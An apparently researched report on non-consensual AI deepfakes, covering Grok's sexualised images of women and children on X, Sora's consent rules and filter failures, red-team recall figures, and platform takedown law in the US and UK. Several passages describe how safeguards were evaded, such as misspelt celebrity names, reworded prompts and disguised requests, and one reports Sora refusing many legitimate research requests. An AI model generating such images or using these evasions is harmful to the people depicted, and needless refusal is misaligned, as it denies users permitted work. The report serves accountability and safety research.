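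When Grok failed to produce the requested image, it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. Otherwise it gave an error message, didn't respond or showed a different person. Some of these failures may have been filter blocks and others faults, so it's impossible to say how often the model itself refused.

Reuters sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. CIR observes that people have abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana "far less visibly" than Grok, and takes this as a sign that basic safeguards work. The Reuters test is better evidence because it compares the replies directly. ChatGPT doesn't post its pictures on a social network, so abuse of it would be less visible even if it were just as common. The test shows that the rivals stop the plain requests used in the mass undressing on X,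 though not that they are safe against a determined user, since Mindgard has got past ChatGPT's safeguards more than once.

Apple and Google could have pressured xAI by removing Grok from their app stores. Both have rules against such apps and had removed similar ones by smaller developers. According to Engadget, neither had acted against Grok or X by the time CCDH published its findings on 22 January, despite an open letter from 28 women's groups and other campaigners.

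The problem persisted into the summer. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may date from before January, so they point to poor removal as much as to continued generation. Guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating openly. In its stock market flotation documents, SpaceX put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

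### The pictures already on X

Blocking new images doesn't remove those already posted. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly available on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. All 29 were at least a week old. One was a selfie a girl had taken before school, which somebody had edited to put her in a bikini. If the sample is representative, nearly 7,000 such images were still up.

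The other 72 were gone, but CCDH's data don't show who removed them or how quickly. After a post was deleted, anyone with the image file's direct address could sometimes still open the picture. There is no comparable figure for pictures of adults, which X had less legal reason to remove.

Women who objected in public got little help. Some argued with Grok under the pictures, and it often replied with an apology and a promise to remove them, but many stayed up. A costume performer called Mikomi wrote a post refusing consent and blocked Grok's account, but people still altered her photos. She told Bloomberg that she couldn't leave X because she needed it for work.

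X had no control over copies of Grok's images on other sites. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that in early January, users of a dark web forum shared topless pictures of girls and said they had made them with Grok. Fixing Grok also doesn't stop people from posting images made with other tools. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that the problem of AI-made sexual images on X goes much further than Grok, and that X blocked his organisation's research into it.

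### Are the users to blame?

X's position has hardly changed since Musk's first warning. In November 2026, the company responded to lawsuits from Virginia and Oregon by saying that people who tried to make sexual images of minors had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok, and that those users should be prosecuted. xAI's terms likewise make users responsible for what Grok produces.

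The users who asked for these pictures bear responsibility, and some of them broke the law. Those who wanted the most explicit material may also have had to work around some safeguards. CIR found two workarounds for making CSAM in 15 minutes on 9 January, so some safeguards were evidently in place.

But this doesn't describe most of what happened on X, where AI Forensics found that users needed no tricks, only short, direct requests. According to Virginia's lawsuit, xAI instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" or "girl" didn't necessarily mean a person was underage. Virginia calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature", designed to attract users to a product that was behind its rivals. X doesn't deny any of these instructions in its published statement, but no court has yet tested the claim about motive.

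US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users publish, but Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, argues that a company whose chatbot creates the image is no longer a passive publisher.

X first threatened its users. Blaming them may be fair, but the threats did very little for the people in the photographs, because the pictures kept coming. They mostly stopped, at least in public, when the company changed the generator.

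### Investigations, lawsuits and national blocks

X acted before any regulator had ruled against it. By 14 January, Ofcom and California's attorney general had opened investigations, the European Commission had ordered X to preserve its documents, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*, a news report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site, says the company went further than the paywall under pressure from European regulators. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but bad publicity and worried advertisers could have had the same effect.

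The national blocks were short. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs after X announced new restrictions, and Rankin describes Indonesia's as temporary too. These governments gave up their leverage while Grok was still sexualising photos in private for Reuters reporters.

The formal cases have moved much more slowly. Ofcom's investigation was still open on 14 October, when the regulator last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom has narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, after the company fixed an unrelated fault that had let some users see pornography without an age check. It hasn't issued even a provisional finding, and promises another update before the end of the year. It could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

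Even a finding against X would leave much of Grok untouched. As Ofcom (2026) explained in February, the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't apply to a chatbot if all three of these are true:

- users can interact only with the chatbot, not with one another;
- it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers;
- it can't generate pornography.

Even where the Act applies to a chatbot, it doesn't cover every image. If the chatbot makes a picture without searching the internet, the Act generally covers it only if it is pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages, or if users can share it with each other on the service. Ofcom therefore said it could investigate how the pictures spread on X, but not how the standalone Grok service created illegal images. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in the UK to ask for an intimate image of someone without that person's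 consent. A user of Grok's website may therefore be breaking the law even when Ofcom has no power to act against the website. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is investigating X and xAI and can ask whether Grok had adequate safeguards.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, and whether X should have sent the Commission a report on those risks beforehand, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission had reached no decision by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

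In the US, Virginia and Oregon have sued Musk's companies, accusing them of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Virginia argues that X's January statements were deceptive because people could still make the images through the app and website. It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, and both states want the companies to hand over any profits from the abuse.

The EU has the same legal gap as the UK. AI Forensics says that the Digital Services Act covers Grok on X but not Grok's website or apps, so stricter enforcement against X could push abuse to Grok.com. A separate EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect at the start of December 2026. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed another law when it has yet to enforce the one it had. She is probably right about pictures on X, but the Digital Services Act may not apply to those that people make privately on Grok's website.

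## What stopped unauthorised videos of real people made with Sora?

OpenAI launched its Sora app on 30 September 2025. The company controlled both the video generator and the social feed where users posted the results, much as one company controlled both Grok and X. Unlike X, Sora started with a rule requiring the consent of living people who appeared in videos, and filters to enforce it. The filters still let through videos of some people who hadn't consented, including the actor Bryan Cranston. The rule didn't protect dead public figures, and OpenAI didn't block fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. until 16 days after the launch, when his estate complained.

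OpenAI never published a count of unauthorised videos, so it's impossible to say how the scale compared with the abuse of Grok.

### The consent rule

To appear in Sora videos, users recorded a "cameo" by filming themselves from several angles and speaking to the camera, following instructions meant to prevent impersonation. They chose who could use their likeness, and the app notified them when somebody did, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says they could see and delete any video with their cameo, including other people's drafts, and withdraw permission at any time. iAfrica reports that OpenAI renamed cameos "characters" after losing a court case to a company called Cameo.

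The Sora 2 system card said OpenAI would block videos of real people who hadn't consented. Filters checked both the prompt and the finished video. Users couldn't upload realistic images of people, or any video. Cameo videos went through additional filters for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud.

The restriction on photos probably protected the pupil's classmate more than any of the other measures, because a generator can't reproduce the likeness of an unknown fifteen-year-old without a photo of her. However, *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), a study of Sora users' comments, found that some people had still made videos from pictures of real people, and that other users asked how the app had let them.

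OpenAI later relaxed the restriction. By 23 March 2026, users could upload photos of friends and family after stating that the people shown had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). The company applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos, and stricter ones still if a photo showed a child. But a pupil who wants to humiliate a classmate can lie about having her consent, which leaves only the filters to protect her.

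Even people who consent to others using their likeness may object to some of the resulting videos. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article, notes that the boxer and influencer Jake Paul let the public use his cameo. A less famous person who did the same might regret it after seeing what strangers made. By March 2026, OpenAI offered an optional setting that restricted embarrassing scenes and major changes to a person's appearance.

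### What the filters caught in OpenAI's tests

Before launch, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from people it had asked to attack the system. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, which tries to comply with every request, and graded the resulting videos. It then measured how much forbidden material the filters blocked and how much permitted material they blocked by mistake.

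| Kind of content | Forbidden material blocked | Permitted material blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

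The middle column is recall. The nearest equivalent for ChatGPT Images 2.0 is its output filter's recall, which was 87.3% in instant mode and 76.9% in thinking mode. Sora's recall appears higher, but the prompts were different, and a model that complies with everything may produce material that is easier to recognise. The table covers only blocks at the output stage, so it doesn't show how much the prompt filter would have added.

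The filters had fewer misses and fewer false alarms on sexual content when it showed a real person. That's encouraging, because this is the most harmful kind of unauthorised video. However, OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each row, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

More importantly, the table has no row for a clothed, non-violent video of someone who hadn't agreed to appear in it. OpenAI's testers probed the likeness rules, but the company didn't publish the results, so the card doesn't show how often Sora would make an ordinary-looking fake of an actor, living or dead.

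### Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead public figures

Users were soon sharing realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing the police. In others, he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech or wrestled with Malcolm X, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025). Sora also produced videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Kurt Cobain. King's daughter Bernice and the daughter of the actor Robin Williams both asked people to stop sending them videos of their fathers.

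Late on 16 October, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced that Sora would no longer depict him, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). OpenAI described this as a pause while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures.

OpenAI had evidently not set its filters to block King, so the failure was in the rule, not the filters. Taken literally, the promise in the system card to block public figures would have covered him, but *Dream machine* (2026) cites a news report from 8 October that the protections for celebrities didn't apply to "historical figures" or the dead. When OpenAI changed the rule, it enforced the new one at the generator.

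The new block couldn't stop the spread of videos already in circulation. Someone replied to OpenAI's announcement on X with a fake clip of King swearing during his most famous speech, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025).

MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI also let representatives of other dead public figures ask for those figures to be excluded from Sora. Sora was therefore supposed to refuse to depict a living person who had not given permission, but it could depict a dead person unless their family objected. *Forgiveness Before Permission* criticises this approach because estates have to search the internet for abuse that OpenAI could have prevented.

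OpenAI defended allowing videos of historical figures by citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting them. The argument has some merit, because film-makers and satirists often portray dead politicians, and a teacher might reasonably want a video of Kennedy for a history lesson. If every estate had to agree first, most of these uses would disappear. But OpenAI also said that families should ultimately control how a public figure's likeness is used, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that allowed videos until they objected. The law is no clearer, because rights over a dead person's likeness vary between US states. In California, heirs hold them for 70 years after the death.

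### Bryan Cranston and the actors' union

In theory, living actors had the protection that King lacked, but Sora still produced Cranston's face and voice without his consent. He reported this to his union, SAG-AFTRA. In a joint statement with Cranston, the union and several talent agencies on 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards and promised to respond quickly to complaints (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

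In this case OpenAI had the right rule, but its filters failed to enforce it. The statement, released 20 days after launch, leaves out when the change took effect, whether the prompt filter or the output filter had failed, and how many other people Sora had imitated.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found that Sora blocked prompts naming the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but on 10 October produced a lookalike when a prompt described him without his name (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). The output filter should have been able to catch this, because it could check the face. When NewsGuard tried the same prompt from several accounts on 15 and 16 October, Sora blocked it, along with similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk. OpenAI may therefore have fixed this weakness within five days, though a handful of attempts can't prove it.

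Cranston had a union and an agency to get OpenAI's attention. Most people have neither, and they may never see a video made of them. SAG-AFTRA's national executive director said that even rights holders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material, according to MPR News (2025).

### SpongeBob, Pikachu and the copyright dispute

The dispute over copyrighted characters came first and produced the fastest change. Sora allowed them by default at launch. Users made videos of SpongeBob as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would "let rightsholders decide how to proceed", according to *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*. Altman suggested he hadn't expected the outcry, and said video "felt more different to images than people expected".

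As with King, the problem was the rule. OpenAI changed the default, and its filters then had to recognise characters they had previously let through. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, complained that infringing videos had spread on Sora and "across social media", so a change to the generator came too late to stop some of them.

A simple list of banned characters wouldn't have worked for long either, because permission can change. OpenAI later agreed a licence with Disney to use its characters in Sora, though VentureBeat cites a report that the deal fell through when OpenAI decided to close the app.

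### A filter can't block what the rules allow

Even a filter with perfect recall would have let the King and SpongeBob videos through, because OpenAI hadn't prohibited them. The same may be true of some racist videos. A civil rights group found that the lack of an explicit ban on "targeted hate" had helped racism, homophobia and misogyny spread on Sora, according to RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025). The filters' 96.8% recall on extremism and hate is consistent with this finding, because the test counted only what OpenAI's policy prohibited.

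OpenAI's testing was poorly suited to finding such gaps because its outside testers concentrated on categories that the rules already covered, such as nudity and self-harm. Finding a missing rule requires asking who would object to videos that the existing rules permit, and the families of dead celebrities were an obvious group to consider first. OpenAI launched by invitation only, partly to learn from early use. But it had already decided to allow historical figures and copyrighted characters, so these uses were foreseeable, and it later had to reverse those decisions.

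Sora's filters didn't always enforce its rules, as Cranston discovered. Researchers told the Guardian that they could generate videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, although Sora's terms prohibited content promoting violence. Ekō, a campaign group, used teenagers' accounts to generate videos of school shootings, drug abuse and self-harm, and found that the feed recommended violent and antisemitic videos to those accounts. Ekō's findings don't show how many attempts failed, so they don't contradict the high recall in OpenAI's tests.

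Changing the rules after launch also annoyed users who had done nothing wrong. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* quotes comments from people who complained that innocent videos were blocked without explanation and that the rules changed from one day to the next. One commenter wrote that there was "no appeal process", although OpenAI promises in its card that users will have a chance to respond to enforcement actions.

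### NewsGuard's test with false news

On 14 October 2025, Rubinson and Chomnalez asked Sora for videos supporting 20 false claims that had recently spread online. Sora made videos for 16 of the claims (80%), including one of a Moldovan election official destroying ballots and one of a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing a boycott of the Super Bowl. It made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations.

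Sora accepted 11 of NewsGuard's 20 claims at the first attempt. NewsGuard reworded the other nine up to twice each and got videos for five of them. Sora rejected the remaining four, two of which were about medicines or vaccines, but NewsGuard couldn't tell why Sora rejected these and not others.

The test used only 20 claims, so the success rate on a larger set of the same kind could easily have been anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The researchers also left out six claims about named public officials because Sora's rules already barred depictions of them. The test therefore measures how well Sora stopped deceptive videos without a recognisable person, not how well it protected people's likenesses.

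This may not contradict the card, in which the filters blocked 95.5% of forbidden political persuasion. A fake news report about an airline may not count as political persuasion, and the card has no category for false news. OpenAI's rules did forbid misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, but a filter can't easily apply such a rule, because an invented news broadcast could also be a scene from a comedy. OpenAI acknowledged before launch that classifiers struggle with some deceptive content because it depends so much on context.

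In January 2026, NewsGuard made 20 Sora videos of false claims to test whether chatbots would recognise them as AI-generated (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026). *AI Fools Itself*, the resulting report, doesn't include how many requests Sora blocked, so it's unclear whether the filters had improved since October.

### Sora videos on other platforms

At launch, every Sora video carried a moving "Sora" logo, but this didn't stop people from believing the videos were real. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos, all still carrying the logo, that users cited as evidence that police had detained and pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters. The fakes drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok.

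How far Sora videos spread without the logo is unknown. Free tools for removing it appeared soon after launch, but neither NewsGuard study counted unmarked videos in circulation. Outsiders may not be able to tell which generator made an unmarked video, or even that it is AI-generated. OpenAI was in the best position to count them, because its internal search tools could trace a video back to Sora, but it published no figures.

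Chatbots usually failed to identify the videos as AI-generated when the logo was missing. Grok failed in 95% of 40 tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Google's Gemini in 78%. With the logo, the failure rates fell to 30%, 7.5% and zero. These figures count a refusal to answer as a failure.

Some videos may never have had a logo to remove. By March 2026, OpenAI said only that "many" Sora videos carried a visible mark, though all contained hidden metadata. Social networks may not read or display that metadata.

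### Google's Veo and other video generators

The available comparison between Sora and its closest rival, Google's Veo, concerns accidents, not real people. *ICAT* (2026) tested whether video models could predict physical dangers, using scenes based on real incidents. Sora 2 refused 42.0% of 12,538 requests, while Veo 3.1 refused 2.1% of 7,428.

This doesn't make Sora the safer product, because the requests served a legitimate research purpose and many of Sora's refusals were arguably mistakes. Veo also rewrites every prompt automatically, which may have removed details that would otherwise have caused a refusal. By resubmitting and rewording their requests, the researchers eventually got 7,272 videos from Sora, the same number as from Veo.

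Veo could make fake news. In May 2025, Johnson (2025) described in *Google’s Veo 3 AI video generator is a slop monger’s dream* making a dozen clips within a day, including news reports. In one, Veo generated its own line of dialogue for a police officer at the scene of a death. Johnson, a journalist, was testing an earlier version and gave no success rate to compare with NewsGuard's.

For other generators, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMDT*, used 780 harmful prompts, some direct and others disguised as harmless requests.

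| Generator | Direct prompts not refused | Direct prompts that produced harmful video | Disguised prompts not refused | Disguised prompts that produced harmful video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Reel (Amazon) | 19% | 8% | 54% | 11% |
| Luma | 58% | 19% | 92% | 14% |
| Pika | 95% | 52% | 100% | 28% |
| Four open models | 100% | 34–46% | 100% | 14–26% |

Amazon's Nova Reel did best, though two of the paper's authors work at Amazon. Pika, also a commercial product, produced harmful videos from direct prompts more often than any of the open models, so a company that controls its generator has not necessarily added effective safeguards. Disguised prompts got past refusals more easily but usually produced less harmful videos, which Potter and colleagues attribute to the models' limited abilities. If so, that protection will shrink as the models improve.

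Video can also be harmful in ways that a single frame doesn't show, such as flashing that could trigger an epileptic seizure, or a sequence that is harmful only as a whole. Potter and colleagues' automated judge could have missed some of these harms, even though it checked ten frames from each clip.

*SafeGen-Bench* (2026) is closer to the pupil's request because it tests generators that animate an uploaded picture. The two commercial models were safer than the three open ones. Average unsafety scores ranged from 17.1 for Runway's Gen3-Turbo to 44.5 for the open model CogVideoX.

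### Sora after the shutdown

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, one day after publishing its updated safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on other products, not to the deepfakes. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

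Sora may return under another company. In October 2026, OpenAI was in talks to let a start-up adapt it for professional film-makers, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. The founders include Bill Peebles, who used to lead the Sora team, and the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg. The two sides hadn't settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the files needed to run it independently. If it gets them, it will presumably have to provide its own filters and consent checks, because much of Sora's protection was in OpenAI's app and the separate systems around the model.

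## How much do the platforms where images spread stop?

Platforms can block further copies of an image once somebody has identified it, but they are much worse at recognising a new one. How quickly they act on a complaint seems to depend on the legal pressure behind it. In a 2024 test, X removed every AI-made nude image that researchers reported as a copyright violation, all within 25 hours, but removed none of those they reported as non-consensual nudity. Nobody knows what share of harmful images platforms stop overall, because undetected images can't be counted.

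### From a complaint to a label

The simplest tool is the user report. The person in the image, or anyone else who sees it, fills in a form, and a moderator or an automated system checks the post against the platform's rules. The platform may then delete the post and suspend the account. Reporting works for images from any generator, but someone has to find the image first, and other people may have seen it by then.

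Platforms can look for copies of a picture by hash matching. Software converts the picture into a short string of digits, called a hash. An ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so for photographs platforms use *perceptual* hashes, which stay almost the same when someone shrinks or recompresses the picture. PDQ, a method that Meta released for anyone to use, turns each picture into 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of them, while two copies of one picture may differ in only ten. A platform might treat up to 31 differences as a match. A higher limit would catch copies that had been edited more heavily, but also more unrelated pictures. Whatever the limit, people can edit an image until it no longer matches, as *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out.

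Victims can add to the lists themselves. An adult can use StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, to compute the hash of an intimate image on her own phone or computer. Participating platforms receive the hash, but the image never leaves her device. NCMEC's Take It Down service does the same for images of people under 18, so the fifteen-year-old classmate in the earlier example would use that one. (The service is separate from the US law of the same name.)

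A classifier can check images that nobody has reported, but it can only detect nudity, not a lack of consent. X allows consensual adult pornography, so deleting everything a nudity classifier flagged would remove a great deal of lawful material. Classifiers are more useful for sexual images of children, where consent is irrelevant, although they still have to estimate age.

Platforms can also block searches for a name, which hides posts without deleting them. Or they can leave an image up and use provenance data to label it as AI-made.

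### Why hash matching misses new images

A hash can only be computed from an existing picture. A generator produces a slightly different picture each time it runs, so the first upload of a new picture matches nothing on any list.

Suppose the pupil makes four sexualised versions of the classmate's photo and posts them in different places. If the classmate finds one and submits its hash, participating platforms can block further copies of it. The other three have different hashes, so they stay up until somebody finds them too. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who criticised NCMEC's statistics, warns in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that victims may struggle to keep up with the number of distinct images AI can produce.

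Hash matching can sometimes block an image before anyone posts it. If a blackmailer sends a woman a fake nude as a threat, she can submit its hash straight away. But she needs the file to create the hash, and she won't have it if the picture is circulating in a group chat she doesn't belong to.

### Taylor Swift, January 2024

In late January 2024, sexual AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. The Verge reported that one post drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X removed it. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members used tools including the image generator Microsoft Designer. They altered celebrities' names to get past its filters and described sexual scenes without using sexual words.

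X deleted posts and suspended accounts, but the images kept appearing. It then blocked searches for Swift's name for about two days. The block also hid posts about her music, and users could get around it by putting her name in quotation marks. Microsoft strengthened Designer's safeguards, and 404 Media reported within days that the company had closed the loophole. This made it harder to produce more such images with Designer but did not remove those already on X.

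Seventeen hours is well within the 48 hours that US law now allows, so X could have complied with today's rule and still shown the post 45 million times. Few victims attract that much attention, but Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that online content peaks within about 30 hours, so for many images most of the damage may be done before the deadline.

### Fifty nude images on X

Later in 2024, Li and colleagues, mostly at the University of Michigan, tested how X handled reports. They used AI to make nude pictures of five women who don't exist, and checked with facial recognition and reverse image searches that the faces matched no real person. They posted each picture ten times, using ten new accounts. Then they posed as the women and reported 25 of the posts through X's copyright form and the other 25 through its non-consensual nudity form.

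| | Reported as copyright violations | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Action against the five accounts that posted them | All temporarily suspended | None |

X's policy was to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who originally posted non-consensual nudity, but the five accounts in the second group didn't receive so much as a message. X had at least ten days to find the images before the first report. They weren't hard to find, since all carried hashtags such as "#porn", but X had no obvious way to know that anyone objected to them.

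The 50 images are weaker evidence than their number suggests. X removed all the reported copies of each picture within minutes of one another, so the 25 copyright removals may reflect only five decisions. The posts averaged eight views each, and X may prioritize complaints about pictures that more people see. Its nudity form also asked for official identification, which could have counted against those reports because the people pictured don't exist. Still, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

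*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Li, 2026, in Hindi) concludes that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The test supports the claim about legal pressure for X. US copyright law exposes a platform to expensive claims if it ignores a valid notice, and in 2024 no federal law did the same for intimate images. Other platforms may have taken their own policies more seriously than X did.

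Copyright is a poor substitute for a law on intimate images. A deepfake victim usually owns, at most, the copyright to the original photo, and only if she took it herself. X also passes the name and address on a copyright complaint to the person who posted the image. If the classmate had taken the original photo, she could file a complaint, but the pupil would learn her home address if he didn't already know it.

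In a preliminary test, the researchers reported one of two identical images. X removed the reported image but left the other up, even when the same account had posted both. So a victim had to find and report every copy.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the audit since the new US law took effect. The closest later evidence comes from the Grok incident, when 29 of 101 sexualised images of children in one sample were still on X at least a week after they appeared.

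### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives reports of intimate images the legal backing they lacked in 2024. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to offer a way to request removal, and to remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the law. The requirements cover both real and AI-made images, and apply to public services that host users' posts, but not to internet or email providers.

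The Act has two important gaps. According to Pfefferkorn, its definition of an intimate image doesn't cover bikini and lingerie pictures, like many of those Grok posted in January. Also, a slightly altered copy of a removed image may not count as identical. The FTC has advised companies to use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing, according to the National Law Review. Perceptual hashes could also catch some altered copies.

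The best evidence on compliance covers whether platforms provide reporting forms, rather than whether they remove the images. *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, published by Indicator, which investigates online deception, describes checks of 16 platforms between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, all but Apple had some way to report such images. Some were hard to find. Bluesky placed the option under "Adult content" and required an account, which a victim may not have. Adverts for paid removal services can also push the free official forms further down the search results.

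X had a reporting form in 2024, but a form doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on the reports. To find out whether platforms now remove images within 48 hours, someone would have to repeat the Michigan test, or the platforms would have to publish their response times, which the Act doesn't require them to do.

The FTC began by writing to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, shortly before the deadline to remind them of the rule. It then warned 12 nudify sites that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). At that rate, a platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could owe $53 million, a serious sum for a small site but one Meta could easily afford. The FTC told the 12 sites that its staff had reason to believe they had broken the removal rules. A nudify site could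 comply with those rules by deleting images on request and still make new ones.

Victims can also complain to the FTC if a platform misses the deadline, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The agency doesn't appear to have fined any platform under the Act so far. Pfefferkorn predicts that enforcement will be politically uneven, with X facing few consequences because of its closeness to the Trump administration, but six months is too short a time to test this.

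The part of the Act that punishes people who post the images has produced a clearer result. In September, James Strahler became the first person sentenced under the Act, according to *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). He received 15 years in prison for crimes that included threats of violence and involved real and AI-made sexual images of numerous victims. The sentence may deter others, but it isn't evidence that platforms are removing images faster.

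### False requests and wrongful removals

A fast removal rule can also lead platforms to take down lawful pictures. Someone could falsely claim to be the person in a sex worker's photo, or report an image just because they dislike it. The platform has 48 hours to decide. It may face a penalty for leaving an illegal image up, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one by mistake. Pfefferkorn points out that the Act doesn't punish false requests made in bad faith or give the user whose picture is removed a right to appeal.

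She worries most about pictures posted by sex workers and by gay and transgender people. President Trump has also told Congress that he would use the law for himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online." An unflattering cartoon of him would not normally count as an intimate image, but a cautious platform might remove it without looking closely.

These dangers are plausible, but there is little evidence for them so far. Critics have described how people could abuse the rule but haven't documented actual cases, and platforms don't have to publish how many requests they refuse or later reverse. Pfefferkorn has asked them to add these numbers to their regular transparency reports by the end of 2026.

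The Michigan audit suggests that a false claim could easily succeed. The researchers filed 25 copyright complaints in the names of invented women with randomly generated addresses, and X accepted all of them. X did some checking, since in a preliminary test it had asked for more information when the complaint was too short, but a longer message was enough. If platforms handle requests under the new Act in the same way, they will quickly help people who lie as well as real victims.

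Platforms could reduce mistakes by letting users appeal, even though the Act doesn't require it. They could keep the picture hidden during the appeal, so a real victim would lose nothing if the user's objection turned out to be false.

### Ofcom's rules in the United Kingdom

The British approach relies more on checking uploads. On 18 May 2026, Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services detect intimate images by hash matching, using a hash list at least as good as StopNCII's (Ofcom, *Statement*, 2026). The measure took effect on 30 September. A service can use another method but must prove that it works equally well. Shortly before the deadline, Ofcom (2026) warned that firms that fail in their duties face fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

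A ministerial statement on the website Parallel Parliament (2026) contrasts hash matching with "case-by-case takedown". Under the American rule, a victim has to ask each platform to act, whereas the British rule lets a single hash block the same image on every participating service. A match doesn't have to trigger automatic deletion, because Ofcom expects the service to judge whether the image is illegal. That could prevent some wrongful removals if reviewers have enough time and information.

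Neither approach solves the problem of the new image. The British rule covers deepfakes, but only once they are on a list.

Ofcom has concentrated on pornography and messaging services, where it considers the risk highest. According to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services by 26 October and opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed pornography services. Several services were adopting StopNCII's list, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK. Blocking keeps the images from most British viewers, but a British woman's picture may still be visible to people in other countries.

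It is too early to say how many images the rule has stopped. Ofcom's figures show that some services changed their practices within weeks of the deadline, but they don't include the number of uploads blocked. SWGfL estimates that more than 369,000 women in the UK suffer intimate image abuse each year, so a few thousand blocked uploads would be a small start. Many of those cases involve real photographs, though, which people may share repeatedly. Hash matching works better on these than on AI images, which someone can replace in seconds.

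The UK has also changed its law to require removal within 48 hours of a report. Ofcom plans to consult by the end of 2026 on how to reflect this in its codes. On 16 November, it announced stronger rules on sexual images of children in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). The government says in DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) that these rules will force pornography sites to use detection technology and platforms to remove users as soon as they share such material.

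### How often platforms label AI images

For a label such as "AI-generated" to appear, the generator has to add provenance data, such as a signed C2PA record of how the image was made. The platform then has to read that data on upload and add the label. If any step fails, viewers see the image without a label.

Platforms often fail to label AI images and videos. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing them on five large platforms, which labelled 169 (33%). *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes Indicator's second audit, for which its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and posted them on the same platforms.

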